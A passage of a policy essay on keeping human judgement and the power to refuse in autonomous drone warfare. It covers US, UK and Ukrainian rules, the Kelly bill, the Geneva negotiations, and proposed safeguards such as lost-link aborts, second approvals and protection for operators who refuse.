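Operators could block a lawful government more easily than they could replace it. Drone crews ordered to repel an invasion, for example, might refuse until their elected government met their political demands. This would hardly ever work if each crew decided separately. Suppose the defence needs 15 of 20 crews, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing a lawful order. The defence fails only if six or more refuse, which happens about once in 3,000 cases. But if six crews agree to refuse together, they can block the defence whenever they choose.

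Crews' independent judgment therefore helps against both dangers when a plan needs many crews. A plotter will struggle to find enough willing crews, and a lawful government will rarely meet enough refusals to block its plans. A close-knit unit that follows its commander in everything is a bigger risk in either case. But operators sometimes need to act together to stop a coup, and the habits that let them do so could also let them blackmail a government.

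Spare crews create a similar dilemma because a commander can use them to replace either a blackmailer or a pilot who won't kill civilians. The case for making operators hard to replace is strongest when the order is to attack the country's own people or institutions. If crews wrongly refuse such an order, the government can usually try police or negotiation instead, but a successful coup may be impossible to undo. During an invasion, by contrast, the country could lose its independence if crews wrongly refuse an order.

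Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to put many lower-ranking officers each in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general can use the weapons only through them. The same idea applies to human operators, who are less dangerous as a group if they serve in separate units under different commanders.

Such a division may make an army slower and less coordinated. In June 2025, Ukraine did the opposite and put drone units from two organisations under a unified command. Nothing in the sources suggests that Brovdi or his crews would turn on their government. They also don't have a monopoly on armed drones, because ordinary Ukrainian brigades fly their own. UNIAN reports that drones from all of Ukraine's forces killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russians in 2026, about two-thirds of Russia's claimed losses.

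## Rules and designs that keep a human decision

A government that wants its drone crews to be able to stop an unlawful strike has to write that power into its rules and build it into its weapons. Most current rules require human judgement without specifying when, so a general can meet the requirement by deciding in advance which types of vehicle a group of drones may attack that day. If an operator later sees that one of those vehicles is full of children, the operator needs a working way to stop the strike and permission to use it.

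### American policy and its overdue revision

The general's breakfast decision could meet Directive 3000.09's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive didn't prohibit any particular weapon.

The Pentagon sometimes makes the directive sound stricter than it is. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive's special review for autonomous weapons would be unnecessary if an operator approved every strike. The official may have been counting the person who launches the weapon as the operator in the loop.

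In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claims that his January AI memo "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. That is probably too strong, since Pentagon officials kept citing the directive that contains this requirement. In November, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the military must have "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

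According to Human Rights Watch, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and on 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic in November.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* adds that the memorandum reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive had become public by early December. On 16 September, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still described the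 2023 version as the rule.

The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or it may have withheld the new text, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the revised doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a person starts an action to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors can at most veto an action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

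New weapons could reach units before anyone outside the Pentagon knows what rule governs them. Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army wants to speed up its fielding of "autonomous fires" and other systems by fiscal year 2028 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

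In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked six questions about the revision, covering friendly fire, enemies who might manipulate the weapons, civilians in countries that host American forces, and what the Pentagon had told its allies. He worried that a revision could limit operators' judgement, but he didn't ask whether an operator could stop a particular strike or what would happen to her if she did. About a week later, he told NOTUS that he hadn't heard back.

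Horowitz is less worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But reliability is no safeguard against unlawful orders, since a reliable weapon will carry those out too. He still thinks Congress could make a difference by requiring by law that a human decide whether to use force.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), goes further than the directive. It would require weapons that let operators supervise an attack and intervene in it or end it, but each of these duties applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could leave out the radio and argue that intervention isn't appropriate for such a design. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for contacting an operator, and an American drone built the same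 way might be certified under the bill. A strict official could refuse, but the wording doesn't clearly require it.

The certification itself would be useful. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to approve any weapon that could choose and attack targets unsupervised before the military fielded it. An independent team would first have to try to defeat the weapon with jamming and deception. A brigade would arguably need this approval before changing a drone's settings to let it choose its own targets. Weapons would also need retesting after any significant software update. But Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that some systems could keep learning after deployment, so their behaviour could drift without an update.

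O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Kelly got a provision into the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the text the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June contains substantial parts of Kelly's bill but mostly follows another, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's text would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but NOTUS notes that it doesn't specify what that judgement would look like. The text is much clearer about nuclear weapons, forbidding the use of AI to decide on a launch.

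The House version tells the Pentagon to update its directive and lets it decide most of the details. As of October, Congress hadn't settled the final bill. Even if the Senate's rules survive, the testing office that would enforce them faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Current U.S. law mostly gives Congress information. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notifying legislators when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. Notification might help them change the policy, but it comes too late to help an operator who is deciding whether to strike.

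The Pentagon doesn't always follow its softer guidelines. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published answers from officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten of more than 300 projects are too few to establish how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

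All these rules could also miss the software that chooses targets before a weapon is involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Reviewers could then ask how long a person spends checking each name that a program like Lavender produces, as well as examining the drone that carries out the strike.

### Britain and Ukraine

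British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American standard, it leaves open when a person gets involved. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes the armed forces minister, Al Carns, as saying there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required". He insisted that this was consistent with current policy, and he may be right, since a minister could decide that in some contexts it is appropriate for nobody to approve the individual strike. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could strain the law on responsibility and civilian protection.

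A weapon built to Carns's description would have the kind of switch Enemark warned about. A commander whose order the operator had just refused might be the most tempted to use it.

The UK government's Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026 may make autonomous targeting normal. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an aviation blog post, reports that at least some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. The post paraphrases this part of the plan instead of quoting it, so it is unclear from the post which weapons the plan covers or whether an operator could still veto a strike. In most of the projects, a person would still set the mission and could refuse to send the drones, but might never see whom they attacked.

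Ukraine's reported ban on letting AI make the final decision to strike is stricter, at least on paper. But the Financial Times reports that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can locate and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of equipment. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. If Ukrainian units use that ability, the ban fails when the operator can no longer object.

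On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory in Latvia's military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, an operator with a working link could have recognised the mistake and turned them away.

### The Geneva mandate

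Governments have discussed an international rule on lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to give government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons, Anews reports. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

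A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. Russia and the United States had resisted a binding treaty in earlier rounds. In 2018, China had called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them very narrowly. Britain has historically argued that existing law is enough, according to MiGFlug. These older positions are only a rough guide to what each government wanted in November.

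The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed chance to begin negotiating a treaty immediately. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would protect operators' refusals better than any of the national rules above, because a person would have to select each human target and could decline to. But a drone that attacks any military lorry targets the vehicle, even though the driver dies too, so his protection would depend on how states wrote the restrictions. The prohibition alone also would not give an operator a way to call off a strike she had already approved, and it would not stop her commander from replacing her.

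### Safeguards that a military could build in

Five safeguards would each address a different threat to an operator's refusal.

| Safeguard | Main cost in combat | Pressure it withstands | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lost link cancels the attack | The enemy can save a target with a jammer | A commander cuts the link to stop the operator from calling off a strike | Somebody changes the setting before launch |
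| Two people must approve | More staff and fewer or slower strikes | One operator is careless, frightened or disloyal | Both see the same false picture or fear the same commander |
| Records of refusals | A few seconds per strike | A commander later denies that anyone objected | The commander uses the records to find reluctant operators |
| Protection for people who refuse | Some justified strikes don't happen | Threats and punishment | A willing replacement |
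| A limit on strikes per operator | More operators or a slower attack | A shortage of operators leaves each with too many targets | A commander lifts the limit in an emergency |

**Lost links.** Suppose pilots confirm 100 targets for drones with terminal guidance, and 60 of the drones then lose their links. If half of those 60 would still hit when allowed to continue, cancelling every attack after a lost link would mean 30 fewer hits for the unit.

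A limit on how long a drone can keep attacking without a link would reduce that loss. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 139 metres in five seconds and 500 metres in 18. If designers set the limit at five seconds, a drone that loses contact 400 metres from its target will abort. If they set it at 18, the drone will reach the target, and nobody will be able to call it off if a person walks up after the link is lost. A brigade might accept 18 seconds for a tank in a field and none for a van on a road that civilians use. Within the range of a fibre-optic cable, it can often avoid the choice by controlling the drone through the cable. Kelly's bill calls for manual control under jamming where the design allows it, but doesn't require a weapon to stop when manual control fails.

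**Two approvals.** A second approval is a stronger check when the commander can't choose who gives it. Suppose a commander with 20 operators wants an unlawful strike, and each operator independently has a 10% chance of agreeing. If he needs any two of them instead of one, his chance of getting approval falls only from 88% to 61%. If the second approval has to come from one particular officer outside his unit, who is also 10% likely to agree, his chance falls to about 9%.

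The outside officer needs her own access to the video, or the commander can deceive her along with everyone else. She will also reject some sound strikes. If she and the operator each wrongly reject one sound strike in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, 81 sound strikes in 100 go ahead instead of 90. For a planned strike on a building, waiting a few minutes for her answer may do little harm. An FPV pilot in a three-second dive can't wait for her, so she would have to approve the target before the dive and leave the pilot to watch for anything new.

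Kelly's bill would require weapons to keep data on target selection and the operator's actions. It would also create a database of incident reports, including cases where software selected a target in violation of the rules of engagement but nobody fired. If an operator stopped such a strike, there would therefore be evidence of the software's error. None of the categories listed in the bill would cover a refusal on grounds of conscience.

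Record-keeping rules can also discourage refusals. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered that any rejected request for counter-drone systems must carry a signed explanation and go to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If a military applied the same rule to strikes, which his order doesn't cover, operators would have to explain refusals but not approvals. It would be fairer to require the same short entry for both, stating what the operator had looked at. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces fly 4,800 missions a day, so if each entry took ten seconds, thousands of people would share about 13 hours of extra work a day.

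Accurate records would also expose an FPV pilot who avoids a strike by crashing the drone in a field and blaming a jammer. To collect this information without deterring such refusals, a military could send the entries to inspectors outside the pilot's chain of command.

**Protection from punishment.** Kelly's bill would protect operators from reprisal for reporting concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls. If software labeled a farmer's stick as a rifle, an operator could safely report the error, but the bill wouldn't protect her if she refused to kill the farmer.

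To protect operators effectively, a military would have to treat withholding fire as part of the job whenever the operator honestly doubted the target's identity, even under a direct order to fire. Units would also have to stop penalising refusals indirectly. If a crew is supposed to inflict ten casualties a month, for example, its commander could assess it without counting missions it declined for a stated reason. Some operators would abuse this protection to avoid fighting, and some enemy soldiers would survive to attack the operator's comrades. A military could limit these harms by protecting refusals of particular strikes while moving people who refuse all strikes to other work, as the RAF did with Jake. Even then, a commander could give the same target to someone else, as Rynearson's did, unless he also had to tell the replacement why the first operator refused.

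**Limits per operator.** It makes more sense to limit how many strikes can await an operator's decision at once than how many vehicles the operator controls. A vehicle limit would be too strict on the flight out and too loose at the target. If each check takes 30 seconds, a brigade that wanted 25 drones to hit 25 targets within the same minute would need 13 people to check them. One person could do it in twelve and a half minutes if the drones arrived one at a time, but many of the targets might have moved by then. Limiting pending strikes also makes a large unlawful attack harder, because the leader needs more people to approve it.

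A commander facing a mass assault will want to lift the limit, and may be right to. The danger is that nobody restores it afterwards, as happened with Patriot's automatic mode. Having the limit return by itself after one hour would lower that risk.

Whoever controls the software settings can remove the time limit on a lost link, the second approval and the cap on pending strikes. A military could put those settings under a separate organisation, so that a unit commander needs permission to change them. This would hinder a unit far less than the Air Force's 2003 demand to authorise every Patriot shot, because the unit would need permission only to change the settings and could keep fighting under the existing ones while it waited.
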